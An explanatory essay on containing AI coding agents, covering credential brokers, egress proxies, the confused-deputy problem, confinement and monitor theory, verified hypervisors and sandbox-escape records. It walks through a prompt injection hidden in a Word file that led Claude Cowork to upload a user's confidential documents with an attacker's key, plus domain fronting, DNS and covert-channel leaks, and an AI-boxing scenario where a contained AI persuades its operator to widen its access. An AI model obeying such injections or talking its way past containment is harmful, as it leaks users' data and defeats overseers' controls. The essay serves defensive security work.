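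A short-lived token with a narrow scope limits the harm from a leak. OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password, supports such tokens. For the GitHub task, the token might allow writing to a single repository (a project's store of code) and expire after an hour. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that credentials expire when the job is complete, and that credentials for high-impact actions be issued only when needed. The agent can still read and copy the token, though, and downloading a repository takes seconds, far less than an hour.

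Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. NIST points to an extension, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, that requires the caller to prove it also holds a private key, so a copied token is useless by itself. This helps much less if the private key is in the sandbox with the token, because hostile code there can use both.

Short expiry times also do little if a system keeps relying on an old permission check. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation checks a customer-support agent's permissions only at start-up. An attacker compromises a scheduling add-on and uses the stored approval to reach account-management functions, and then billing and refunds. The agencies therefore advise checking authorisation for each request.

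With a credential broker, the agent never receives the GitHub token. The broker runs outside the sandbox and adds the token to the requests it approves. Anthropic's deployment guide recommends this design, as does NVIDIA's red team, which tests the company's AI systems by attacking them.

### One push through a broker

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the broker for Claude Code's cloud sessions. The agent works in a sandbox and uses git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. When the agent publishes a change, known as a push, git connects to the broker and identifies itself with a limited credential that Anthropic created for this purpose, so the real GitHub token is never in the sandbox.

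The broker checks that the limited credential is valid, that the push is going to the right repository, and that it affects only the branch, or line of development, configured for the session. If all three checks pass, the broker attaches the real token and forwards the push to GitHub, which accepts it because the token is valid. The agent learns whether the push succeeded but never sees the token. If a prompt injection makes the agent push to a different branch, the broker rejects the push, even if the real token would have allowed it.

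Docker Sandboxes uses a similar broker on the user's machine. According to Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools*, a program on the host gets the user's token from GitHub's command-line tool, where the user is signed in, and keeps it for 55 minutes by default. The sandbox contains only a placeholder. When the agent contacts GitHub, a proxy on the host puts the real token into the request. The host program can also fetch keys from the vaults 1Password and AWS Secrets Manager, so a vault can supply a key without the agent receiving it.

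The two brokers keep the token equally secret but restrict its use differently. Anthropic's broker limits pushes to one branch. Docker's setup lets the agent open issues, create pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and otherwise use GitHub as it could if it ran on the host.

Programs normally encrypt their traffic to GitHub from end to end, so a proxy in the middle cannot add a token. Anthropic offers two solutions. The agent can use a tool that passes its request to a service outside the sandbox, which makes its own encrypted connection. Alternatively, the operator can configure the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate. The proxy then decrypts each request, adds the token and encrypts it again for GitHub. This works with most ordinary programs, but the operator has to manage the certificates, and the proxy can read everything the programs send.

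### What the broker guarantees

If the broker, the sandbox and the host software beneath them work correctly, an attacker who controls everything inside the sandbox cannot read or copy the GitHub token, so they cannot use it later from another computer.

The guarantee covers only the broker's copy of a secret. Another copy may be in a settings file in the project folder, or the user may type one into the chat. NIST notes that agents can ask users for more information during a task, which could include passwords. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, warns against using its version of these requests for sensitive information. Some services also let callers create new keys. If the broker allows a request to create one, the agent receives a new secret that it can copy.

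The larger limitation is that the agent can still use the token's authority. It can push harmful code to its permitted branch. If the broker's rules are loose, it can also delete other people's work or post private code in a public comment.

Tight rules are hard to write. OpenShell's sample policy for pushing to one repository forbids deleting a branch through GraphQL, one of GitHub's two main programming interfaces. But it allows every kind of request to that repository through the other interface, REST, which can also delete branches. An operator who noticed only the first rule would wrongly think the branches were safe.

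### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy", which David C applies to language models, comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy's example is a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler recorded statistics about its own use, and Tymshare let it write them in a system folder that also contained the billing records.

The compiler let users name a file for its debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

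Hardy traces the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the user's permissions for the user's files and its own permission for the statistics, and it had no way to specify which it was using. Tymshare added a way to switch between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and the fix did not extend easily to permissions for things other than files.

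Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorise its use. Under that system, the user would have given the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have directed the compiler's output there.

An agent behind a broker is in much the same position as the compiler. It acts with the authority of the user whose token the broker adds to its requests, but it may follow instructions from anyone whose text it reads. For example, a stranger who has no permission to change a GitHub project's code can post a comment telling the agent to change it. If the agent obeys, the broker can't distinguish its request from one the user wanted.

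The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a more expensive version. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs show a trusted agent carrying out permitted actions, which delays detection.

An agent with a capability for one branch could do less harm than one with a token for a whole account. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems differ fundamentally from ordinary access control.

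But Hardy's solution also relies on the program using each capability for its intended purpose. A programmer can write a compiler that does this, but a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's comment as a single run of text, so it may still use the user's capability to do what the stranger wants.

### Controlling where traffic can go

NVIDIA's red team considers egress control mandatory but only recommends keeping secrets from the agent. Blocking connections to unknown destinations protects source code and documents as well as passwords, and makes it harder for an attacker to control the machine remotely. Egress control also depends on file restrictions, because, as Anthropic notes, an agent without them could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access.

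The usual default is to deny all connections, so an agent can contact nothing until the operator adds a destination. In one of Anthropic's recommended setups, the container has no network connection at all, only a local channel to a proxy outside. This is stricter than setting an environment variable that directs programs to the proxy, because some programs ignore that variable and will bypass the proxy if they have another route. In a container with no other route, those programs fail to connect.

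Data can also leave through DNS, the system that translates names such as github.com into numerical addresses, because a program can hide stolen data in the names it looks up. NVIDIA recommends sending these lookups only to trusted servers. For destinations not on the approved list, it suggests asking the user each time, with company-wide blocks that the user cannot override.

The proxy must check that each connection matches an approved destination. By default, Anthropic's sandbox runtime checks only the host name that the program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic. Hostile code can exploit this through domain fronting, giving the proxy an approved name but requesting a different site inside the encrypted connection. This can work when one hosting company serves both sites.

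Even an accurate host name does not identify the account a program is using or show whether the program is downloading or uploading. If an operator approves github.com so that the agent can fetch a library, the agent may also be able to upload files to a stranger's repository.

A proxy that decrypts traffic can apply more precise rules. OpenShell's default policy lets programs read from GitHub but not write to it. In NVIDIA's tutorial, Claude tries to upload a small program, and the proxy blocks the request and records its type and path. The user then permits writes to that one repository, and the next attempt succeeds. The rules can also limit which programs may connect to each destination.

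Such a proxy handles all of this traffic in readable form, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base. A gateway can also contain flaws, as a package proxy did in the OpenAI intrusion of July 2026.

### How files left Claude Cowork

In Claude Cowork, files leaked through a network filter that worked as designed. Cowork's virtual machine blocked traffic to almost every outside address, but it had to allow Anthropic's API, which programs use to access Claude, because Cowork could not function without it. That API also lets any customer with an account key upload files to their own account.

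In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, the security company PromptArmor published a demonstration titled *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. In it, a user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a Word file that appears to contain instructions for analysing them, like those people share in online forums. The file also contains a prompt injection in practically invisible text.

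When the user asks for an analysis, Claude follows the hidden instructions and uploads the largest document to Anthropic's API, using an account key that the attacker included in the text. Cowork does not ask for approval at any point. The attacker can then open the document in their own Anthropic account and ask Claude questions about it. In the demonstration, the document was a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

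The sandbox worked as designed. Claude read only files that the user had shared, the virtual machine confined its commands, and the filter passed traffic to an approved address. The user's credentials stayed on the host, and a broker protecting them would have made no difference, because the attacker supplied a different key. The attacker exploited Claude's permission to read the folder, much as the Tymshare user exploited the compiler's permission to write.

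PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for the main demonstration. In a different scenario, it got Opus 4.5 to leak customer records the same way, although that model was known to resist prompt injection better. Newer models have replaced both, but the weakness was in the filter's rule and would have remained with any model that could still be misled.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same flaw in Claude's chat service before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. For Cowork, Anthropic had advised users to watch for suspicious actions and avoid sharing sensitive files. PromptArmor agreed with Willison that it was unfair to expect this vigilance from non-programmers. Anthropic began updating the virtual machine after the disclosure, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration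 via Prompt Injection*.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine to intercept requests to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request settings that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's.

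An attacker who gains full control of the virtual machine may be able to disable or bypass a proxy that runs inside it. Mehta and Agarwal (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, draw on a year of running Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft agent with access to live systems. They warn that a single tool call could bypass a control within an agent's reach. Anthropic's fix closes the route that PromptArmor demonstrated, but it is a weaker boundary than the hypervisor.

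After the incident, Anthropic concluded that approving an address is better understood as granting capabilities, because an agent can use every function available there. It had previously thought of its list of approved addresses as a filter on destinations. When Anthropic approved the API so that Cowork could reach Claude, it also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

A list of host names may be enough for a site that only offers downloads, but it gives little protection on a platform where strangers can open accounts and receive files or messages. There, the operator needs rules about accounts and functions, and a proxy that can enforce them.

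### Giving agents their own identities

The new proxy can recognise Cowork's requests because each virtual machine has its own token. Agent identity applies the same idea to the other services an agent uses. NIST reports that people commonly give agents their personal or work credentials. A service then cannot tell the agent from the user, and it logs everything the agent does as the user's activity. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it.

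The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic keys. They also advise organisations to keep a register of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents running, and refuse access to any agent or key not on it.

Companies can build much of this from existing standards. SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and OAuth lets users delegate part of their access. NIST says the work is less advanced for consumer services, where a business has little control over the agents its customers bring and may not be able to tell them from people.

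Cowork's virtual machine receives a token that Anthropic can revoke without revoking the user's access. Anthropic has not decided whether agents in general should have independent identities or act as extensions of their users, and expects the answer may be a mixture of the two.

An agent that inherits all of a user's permissions can do anything the user can. An agent with its own permissions may serve several people and give one of them access that only another should have. The agencies give the example of a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

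Teleport's *Secure Agent Environment* describes Beams, a product that runs agents in isolated environments and uses Teleport's identities to control and record their access. Teleport recommends giving the user, the environment and the agent separate identities, and setting an expiry time for each virtual machine. Teleport says this design makes it impossible to bypass the controls with other credentials, such as a stray cloud key. That is true only if every connection must pass through a system that checks Teleport's identities.

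1Password is developing its own architecture and treats identification, enrolment, authentication and authorisation as separate problems. Even a perfect identity system would show only which agent made a change and for whom, not whether the user or a hidden comment had prompted it.

Official guidance is still in progress. In comments to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, wrote that current practice with AI agents often breaks decades-old security principles. It added that many of the risks do not come from faulty token formats or encryption.

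*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how companies can apply existing standards to agents. The project would initially exclude external agents from untrusted sources. The proposal received more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of an Identiverse conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

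NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the responses and is still inviting comments. It planned to finish the project with a practice guide, which would include working examples built with commercial products. The project's current page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI".

In the proposal, Booth and colleagues ask how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do, a question that applies to every design described here. OpenShell's tutorial gives a partial answer, which is to start with narrow access and widen it each time a refused request turns out to be justified. That works only while people examine each refusal carefully. NIST compares agents that ask for permission too often to criminals who send repeated login prompts until the victim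 accepts one.

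## What can be proved about containment

Sandboxes, brokers and gateways close the routes their designers thought of. A proof that an agent cannot leak a secret has to account for every route, including effects that nobody intended as communication. Lampson explained why this is hard in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973).

### The confinement problem

Lampson imagines a customer who runs another person's program, the service, on confidential data. Access controls can keep the service away from the customer's other files, but the service has to read the data it works on and may pass that data to the service's owner. If the service gives wrong results, the customer has evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson calls a program confined if it cannot pass information to anyone except its caller. When an agent is hijacked, the commands it runs correspond to the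 service, and the attacker who planted the prompt injection corresponds to the service's owner.

Lampson sorts possible leaks into three categories. Storage channels are files, messages and anything else that the service can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels carry information the outsider is supposed to receive, such as the bill for the service, in which the service can encode a few extra bits. The API through which documents left Claude Cowork was a legitimate channel, because Cowork could not work without it. Covert channels are side effects of running the service that were not meant to carry information. For example, a service can vary how heavily it uses the disk, and another program on the same machine can detect the changes in speed.

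A program is confined if it keeps no memory between calls and never calls any other program, including the operating system. Disposable environments partly meet the first condition, but hardly any useful program could meet the second. Lampson therefore offered a weaker rule, under which everything the program calls must be either confined itself or trusted not to leak. The operating system has to be trusted, so its developers must find and block every channel through which it could leak information. Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

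To block a legitimate or covert channel, the customer has to control what goes into it. A bill can follow a published formula, so that the customer can compute it independently. An operating system can slow a program to a prescribed pace or add meaningless disk reads to hide the real pattern. These measures reduce performance. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise Lipner's 1975 reply to Lampson, which concluded that designers can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of performance, but that closing covert channels seems to carry an unreasonable performance penalty. One idea was to give each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity, but users can also tell the time without the computer.

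Lampson's cheaper alternative is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

### What a limit on bandwidth protects

The time a leak takes is the size of the secret divided by the capacity of the channel. A typical encryption key has 256 bits, so a channel that carries 1 bit per second leaks it in about four minutes. A terabyte of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, contains 8 trillion bits and would take about 250,000 years to leak at the same rate.

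| Channel capacity | 256-bit key | 50 kilobytes of text | 1 terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 4.6 days | 250,000 years |
| 1,000 bits per second | 0.3 seconds | 7 minutes | 250 years |
| 1 million bits per second | Under 1 millisecond | 0.4 seconds | 3 months |

A bandwidth limit can therefore protect a large asset. To keep a terabyte of weights from leaving within a year, a company has to hold total outflow, which it can measure at the edge of its network, below about 32 kilobytes per second. To protect a 256-bit key for a year, the limit would have to be about one bit every 34 hours, which an agent could exceed by giving its user a one-word answer each day.

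Lampson points out that a program can leak information reliably even through a noisy channel. As long as the program has some effect on the system, a suitable encoding gets the information through however faint the signal, although the rate may be very low.

Small secrets need a different defence, such as a broker that keeps the key outside the sandbox so that the contained program has no key to leak. Expiry times help only if the secret expires before all of it can leak. At 1 bit per second, an attacker could copy a 256-bit token 14 times before a one-hour limit ran out.

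### What a monitor can enforce

Firewalls, permission checks and policy proxies all monitor a program and block certain steps. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules such a mechanism can enforce. His monitor observes the steps a program has taken and the one it is about to take, and it stops the program if that step would break the rule. It cannot observe later steps or what the program would have done with other inputs.

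Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. More exactly, *P* is a safety property if every execution that violates *P* has a finite opening part after which no continuation can satisfy *P*. The monitor must act before the program completes that part.

His example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything, and moves to "file read" when the program opens a file. From then on it blocks every attempt to send. A rule like this would cut off the coding agent in the earlier examples from the network once it had opened the private key, whatever its reason.

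A monitor cannot enforce the rule people usually want, which is that the key must not influence any message. Whether a message reveals the key depends on what the program would have sent if the key had been different, and the monitor observes only one execution. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as that the program may send nothing after it reads the key, which prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages. A monitor also cannot enforce a rule that users must eventually get service, because at any moment the service might still arrive later.

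Schneider also warns that the rule works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending, including those buried deep in the system. Lampson thought nobody could be sure of completing such a list. A monitor proved correct for the listed channels can still miss a covert one.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this theory to agents that send email and make payments. A gate in front of the agent's tools can enforce a daily cap on transfers, because it only has to keep a running total. It can also block all messages after the user withdraws permission. It cannot guarantee that a confirmation follows every payment, because payments are irreversible and blocking them would also stop agents that were going to send the confirmation.

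A ban on emailing personal data is hard to enforce because the gate has to judge whether a text contains such data, and any classifier that does this makes mistakes. Catching more violations then means blocking more harmless emails. Ray shows that each such judgement has a best possible trade-off between the two, which no additional software can improve without new information.

Some rules refer to earlier events. For example, a gate may allow an irreversible action only if the session record shows that it was approved. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an attacker can write into some of the content on which such rules depend. Proofs about the rules cannot fix this. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) use a proof checker to verify rules that track sensitive data from file to file, but they leave kernel exploits and sandbox escapes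 out of scope.

Even a perfectly enforced rule about single actions may not make the whole task safe. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found that run-time monitors give guarantees for only one or a few steps, and that no current system reliably ensures at scale that a task made up of safe actions is itself safe.

### The undecidability argument

A more ambitious controller would predict whether a program will cause harm and, if so, stop it beforehand. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no such controller can work for a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human.

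The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a procedure called Harm can always determine, in finite time, whether running any given program on any given input will harm people. Now take any program *T* and input *I*, and write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* finishes, does something harmful. HaltHarm causes harm exactly when *T* finishes, so applying Harm to HaltHarm would reveal whether *T* ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can solve this problem, known as the halting problem, for every program and input, so Harm cannot exist.

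Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem.

The mathematics is sound and largely old. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs do. Critics of the conclusion object that engineers only have to reason about particular programs, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge argued in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Similarly, the paper notes, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Developers can also write programs in ways that make proofs easier, and could design an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

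That last suggestion does little for coding agents, whose job is to write and run new programs. A better reply for them starts from the paper's definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. A sandbox does neither, because it blocks a program from opening a private key even if the program would only check the file's format, and it lets a program ruin any file the policy allows it to change.

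A sandbox restricts a program's interfaces, so it works without predicting the program's behavior. Suppose HaltHarm runs in a sandbox and its harmful step needs a forbidden system call. HaltHarm makes that call only if *T* finishes, and the kernel then blocks it, so nobody has to determine in advance whether *T* will finish.

The proof relies on this kind of isolation. It requires that HaltHarm do no harm before its last step, and Alfonseca and colleagues say this holds because *T*, as an abstract machine, is isolated from the external world.

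The result from Alfonseca and colleagues does apply to decisions about what may leave the sandbox. They begin with an ideal box in which experts test an AI and decide whether to release it, but no general test can be right about every program. The same limit affects the broker that passes an agent's code to GitHub. The broker can check the repository and the branch, but it cannot correctly classify every possible program as harmful or harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods may make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero.

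### Verified kernels and hypervisors

A sandbox's restrictions hold only if the kernel or hypervisor enforces them correctly. The undecidability result does not rule out proofs about particular programs such as these. In formal verification, engineers specify mathematically what the software should do and prove that it does so. A program called a proof assistant checks every step of the proof.

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. According to the survey *Formalization of security* (2026), the kernel's developers used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove several of its security properties. One of these is noninterference, which means that an observer sees the same thing in any two executions that differ only in one program's secret data, so the secret does not reach the observer. A monitor cannot enforce this because it would need to see both executions, but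 a proof about the code covers every execution.

The seL4 theorem assumes that the hardware behaves as the developers' model describes, and it does not cover timing. The theorem models an observer who sees the values in files, messages and memory, but not how long an operation took. It therefore does not cover Lampson's example of a program that varies its load on the machine. Timing is hard to include because processor manuals define what each instruction computes but specify very little about how long it takes.

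Hypervisors are harder to verify because they are larger and share more hardware between guests. *Formalization of security* describes proofs of confidentiality and integrity for a model of KVM, the Linux component that Firecracker relies on. The proofs apply to the running system only as far as the model matches it.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) now uses a verified component in its commercial cloud. Saidi reports in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that it is available on all servers with Graviton5, the company's own processor. The Isolation Engine sits between customers' virtual machines and the rest of the hypervisor, which can access customers' memory, processor state and devices only through the engine. This separation keeps the engine small enough to verify, and customers do not have to trust the larger hypervisor with their data.

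*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes the main theorems. Functional correctness means that the engine does what its specification requires. Confidentiality, a version of noninterference, means that an observer cannot distinguish two states of a virtual machine that differ only in private data, except through information the specification allows out. Integrity means that operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of another unchanged. The proofs also rule out many memory errors that attackers exploit, as well as crashes from run-time errors.

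In the earlier notation for a guarantee, *P* is the secrecy and integrity of one virtual machine's private data, and *A* is anyone who controls another virtual machine or the rest of the hypervisor. The trusted computing base *T* includes the processor and, because AWS wrote the engine in Rust, the Rust compiler. Saidi lists both as assumptions.

In a December 2025 announcement, Mulligan described the engine as correct for all operations, but later accounts are narrower. Chong, Dockins and colleagues presented about 330,000 lines of models and proofs at a 2026 conference on theorem proving. They say the proofs cover the core operations for managing virtual machines, power management, some utility functions and part of the handling of memory faults. The proofs do not yet cover the management of attached devices or the virtual interrupt controller, which signals events to a virtual machine.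 An escape through a flaw in that code would not contradict anything AWS has proved. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs, who could then check what is covered.

None of the published theorems concerns timing. AWS addresses some timing leaks by dividing up the hardware. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, different customers never share the small, fast memories closest to a processor core or run on the same core complex at the same time. This rules out leaks that depend on sharing those parts, a kind researchers have found in real processors. Customers still share other hardware, so this sensible design does not prove that timing reveals nothing.

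A verified hypervisor makes it much less likely that an agent can break into a neighbouring virtual machine. But its proof does not cover the project folder that the operator shares with the agent, the addresses the agent is approved to contact, or the access that a token grants.

Verification may become more common as AI takes on some of the work. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) aims to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, with the help of AI agents.

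### Airlock

In a confidential virtual machine, the processor and a small amount of trusted firmware keep the guest's memory secret, even from the hypervisor. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) reports proofs of confidentiality, integrity and availability for a model of AMD's version of this technology.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), from Imperial College London and Microsoft, uses confidential virtual machines to contain agents. It starts from a condition that Schneider also set, that the program under control must not be able to tamper with the monitor. NVIDIA's OpenShell normally runs the agent and its supervisor, the component that applies the policy, in separate containers. An agent that takes over the kernel that both containers share can change the supervisor's rules and erase its logs. Airlock puts the agent and the supervisor in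 separate confidential virtual machines.

The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk. When the agent pushes code to GitHub, a small program in its machine passes the request to the supervisor through memory that only the two machines can access. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request against the policy, replaces the agent's fake credential with the real one, and opens the connection through its own network card. File requests follow a similar path. If the agent takes control of its machine's kernel, it can forge any request, but the supervisor still checks each one.

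To enforce this arrangement, the firmware confirms that each machine started with the expected software, reserves the shared memory for the pair and cuts off the memory that the agent's machine shared with the host. Neither the agent nor the host can undo these settings while the machines run.

Abdollahi and colleagues set out four guarantees, each with limits.

| Guarantee | What it covers | Where it stops |
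|---|---|---|
| Policy enforcement | The supervisor still checks file and network requests after the agent has taken over its own machine | Harmful use of a service that the policy allows |
| Credential isolation | The agent cannot read real credentials from the supervisor's machine, which adds them only to approved requests | A service that repeats the credential in its reply |
| Channel protection | The host cannot read or change traffic between the two machines, or impersonate either | A host that delays or stops the machines |
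| Audit integrity | The agent cannot prevent or alter log entries, and earlier entries survive a later takeover of the supervisor's machine | Some file and network records from the last few seconds before a takeover |

The supervisor's machine sends audit records to an external ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection opens only after the ledger has stored its record, because nobody can take back data once it has been sent. File accesses do not wait for the ledger, so their newest records may be lost.

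The trusted computing base consists of the processor, the firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine, including a complete Linux kernel, the policy engines and the audit service. The agent can reach this software only through a small interface, but a serious flaw behind that interface would break the first two guarantees. Abdollahi and colleagues support their claim, which holds even against a malicious host, with a written security analysis, whereas AWS has machine-checked proofs of a narrower claim about its engine.

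Airlock does not protect against physical attacks or denial of service, and it needs additional software to stop someone from replacing stored data with an older version. It also does not cover misuse of authorised services, such as the upload PromptArmor demonstrated on Claude Cowork. A supervisor that checks only the destination and type of request would allow such an upload and record the connection.

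Some covert channels also remain. The host still handles certain accesses to virtual devices, and an agent working with a malicious host could encode data in those accesses or their timing. Shared processor hardware could provide other channels. Airlock reduces the number of these channels but does not guarantee a limit on their capacity, so by the arithmetic above, a short secret in the agent's machine could leak in minutes. Airlock keeps credentials in the other machine, which makes them safer, but it cannot do the same with the user's documents because the agent has to read them.

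To measure the slowdown, Abdollahi and colleagues ran OpenClaw with the GPT-6.1 Sol model on 12 tasks, six times each. Tasks took 91.4 seconds on average, 7% longer than the 85.7 seconds with ordinary OpenShell in a single confidential machine. Local work slowed by 33%, but the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. The audit log added another 3.6 seconds, mainly because each new encrypted connection waited about a quarter of a second for the ledger.

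Some operations slowed down far more. Data moved between the two machines at less than half the speed of the single-machine setup. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14%, but when a program waited for each small write to reach the disk before continuing, throughput fell by 35% and the typical delay grew 2.5-fold. Databases often write this way, so an agent that runs one could be noticeably slower.

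These figures are provisional. Airlock requires an Arm technology that was not available in any commercial processor, so Abdollahi and colleagues measured performance on a small development board that imitates it in software. They expect lower overhead on real hardware. The board also lacks the hardware checks that the isolation depends on, so the trial could not test how strong the isolation is.

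### The operator as a channel

Airlock's guarantees also assume that the user chooses the right policy. An older literature on "AI boxing" examined what happens if the contained system can influence that person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described boxing as a way to control a superintelligence by limiting its physical and informational contact with the world. He argued that even minimal communication prevents a full guarantee of safety.

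Alfonseca and colleagues describe a proposal to build an AI that takes no actions and only answers questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, challenged this idea with an experiment in 2002. He played the AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper, by text alone, to release him, and he reported succeeding. The evidence is thin because he kept the conversations private and only a few people took part, but it showed that a gatekeeper's determination is not reliable.

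Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, suggested in 2012 that operators restrict the AI to yes-or-no answers. This limits bandwidth to one bit per answer, the kind of limit Lampson had in mind. Persuasion by conversation becomes much harder, and leaking a large file would take centuries. But one bit can still have large consequences if the question is whether a new drug is safe or whether the AI is ready for release. Yampolskiy thought operators should never let such a system out of its box. James Babcock and colleagues later examined the trade-off behind that advice, which is that the most secure box could also make the AI useless.

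Today's agents hold long conversations with the people who set their limits. Suppose an agent behind Airlock says it needs access to one more website to finish a job, and the user adds the address to the policy. If an attacker controls that site, the agent can send the user's files there. The supervisor enforces the new policy correctly, the ledger records the connection, and all four guarantees still hold.

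## Known flaws: vulnerability records and product audits

A containment guarantee holds only while the software in its trusted computing base works as specified. A reported flaw in that software usually gets a number in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Engineers can use these entries to see which boundaries have failed and how.

### Two years of flaws in isolation software

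*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examined the isolation software underneath five AI sandbox products. It found 11 flaws that the vulnerability catalogue listed between 20 May 2024 and 20 May 2026.

| Software | Product that uses it | Flaws | What they allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc (containers) | Daytona | 4 | Four escapes, one of them limited |
| gVisor | gVisor | 3 | Two leaks of host information, one gain of privileges inside the sandbox |
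| Firecracker (microVMs) | E2B | 2 | One overwriting of host files, one potential escape |
| Cloud Hypervisor (microVMs) | arrakis | 2 | One leak of host data, one potential escape |
| libkrun (microVMs) | microsandbox | 0 | – |

A potential escape is a flaw that could lead to control of the host, but for which nobody has published a complete attack.

The catalogue gained about 3,500 Linux kernel flaws in the same two years. These matter most for containers, which share the host's kernel. Far fewer of them help an attacker inside gVisor or a microVM.

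Andronchik and Lokhmakov count 13 escapes among the 16 flaws ever catalogued in runc. gVisor has had one escape, in 2018. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes Leaky Vessels, a runc flaw from early 2024 that left open a reference to a host folder, which a container could use to escape. In November 2025, runc's maintainers disclosed three more escapes on one day, all in the code that prepares the files and folders a container can see.

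These counts don't show how many flaws remain, because a flaw enters the catalogue only if someone looks for it, finds it and reports it. libkrun's count is zero, but its developers document no fuzzing (automatically testing a program with huge numbers of generated inputs), and it has about 2,100 stars on GitHub compared with Firecracker's 34,200. Andronchik and Lokhmakov think the most likely explanation for the zero is that few people have searched, so they leave libkrun out of their ranking. gVisor's developers fuzz it continuously and publish the results, which tends to raise the count while lowering the number of flaws left.

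Delays in record-keeping also distort the counts. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov repeated their search after six weeks, the number of kernel flaws recorded for May 2025 had risen from 28 to 86, because the US national database was still adding old entries.

The overlap between independent searches is better evidence of how many flaws a product has than a count of the flaws found. If two teams each find 10 flaws and 5 of them are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 10 / 5 = 20, by a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. If only one is the same, the estimate is 100. For software, the estimate is usually too low because both teams tend to find the flaws that are easiest to find.

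### Virtual machine escapes, 2008 to 2026

In 2008, Core Security Technologies found that a program in a VMware virtual machine could misuse the shared-folder feature to reach the rest of the host's disk. A year later, the security company Immunity demonstrated Cloudburst, an escape through VMware's simulated display. The VENOM flaw of 2015 was in QEMU's simulated floppy-disk controller, a device that few people still needed. Firecracker's designers simulate so little hardware because of cases like these.

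A 2016 flaw in Xen, another widely used hypervisor, arose because Xen saved time by skipping a full check on memory changes it classed as safe, and some of those changes were unsafe.

Xen's developers disclosed a similar mistake on 3 November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Xen Hypervisor Flaws Let One Malicious VM Read and Write Any Other* (2026), when Xen copied data between virtual machines in batches, it reused the results of earlier permission checks, even in some cases that needed a new check. One malicious guest could therefore read and change the memory of every other virtual machine on the host, including the one that manages the rest. The flaw affects every version since 4.6, which came out in 2015. Anthropic found it using Claude, and another company's researchers later found it independently.

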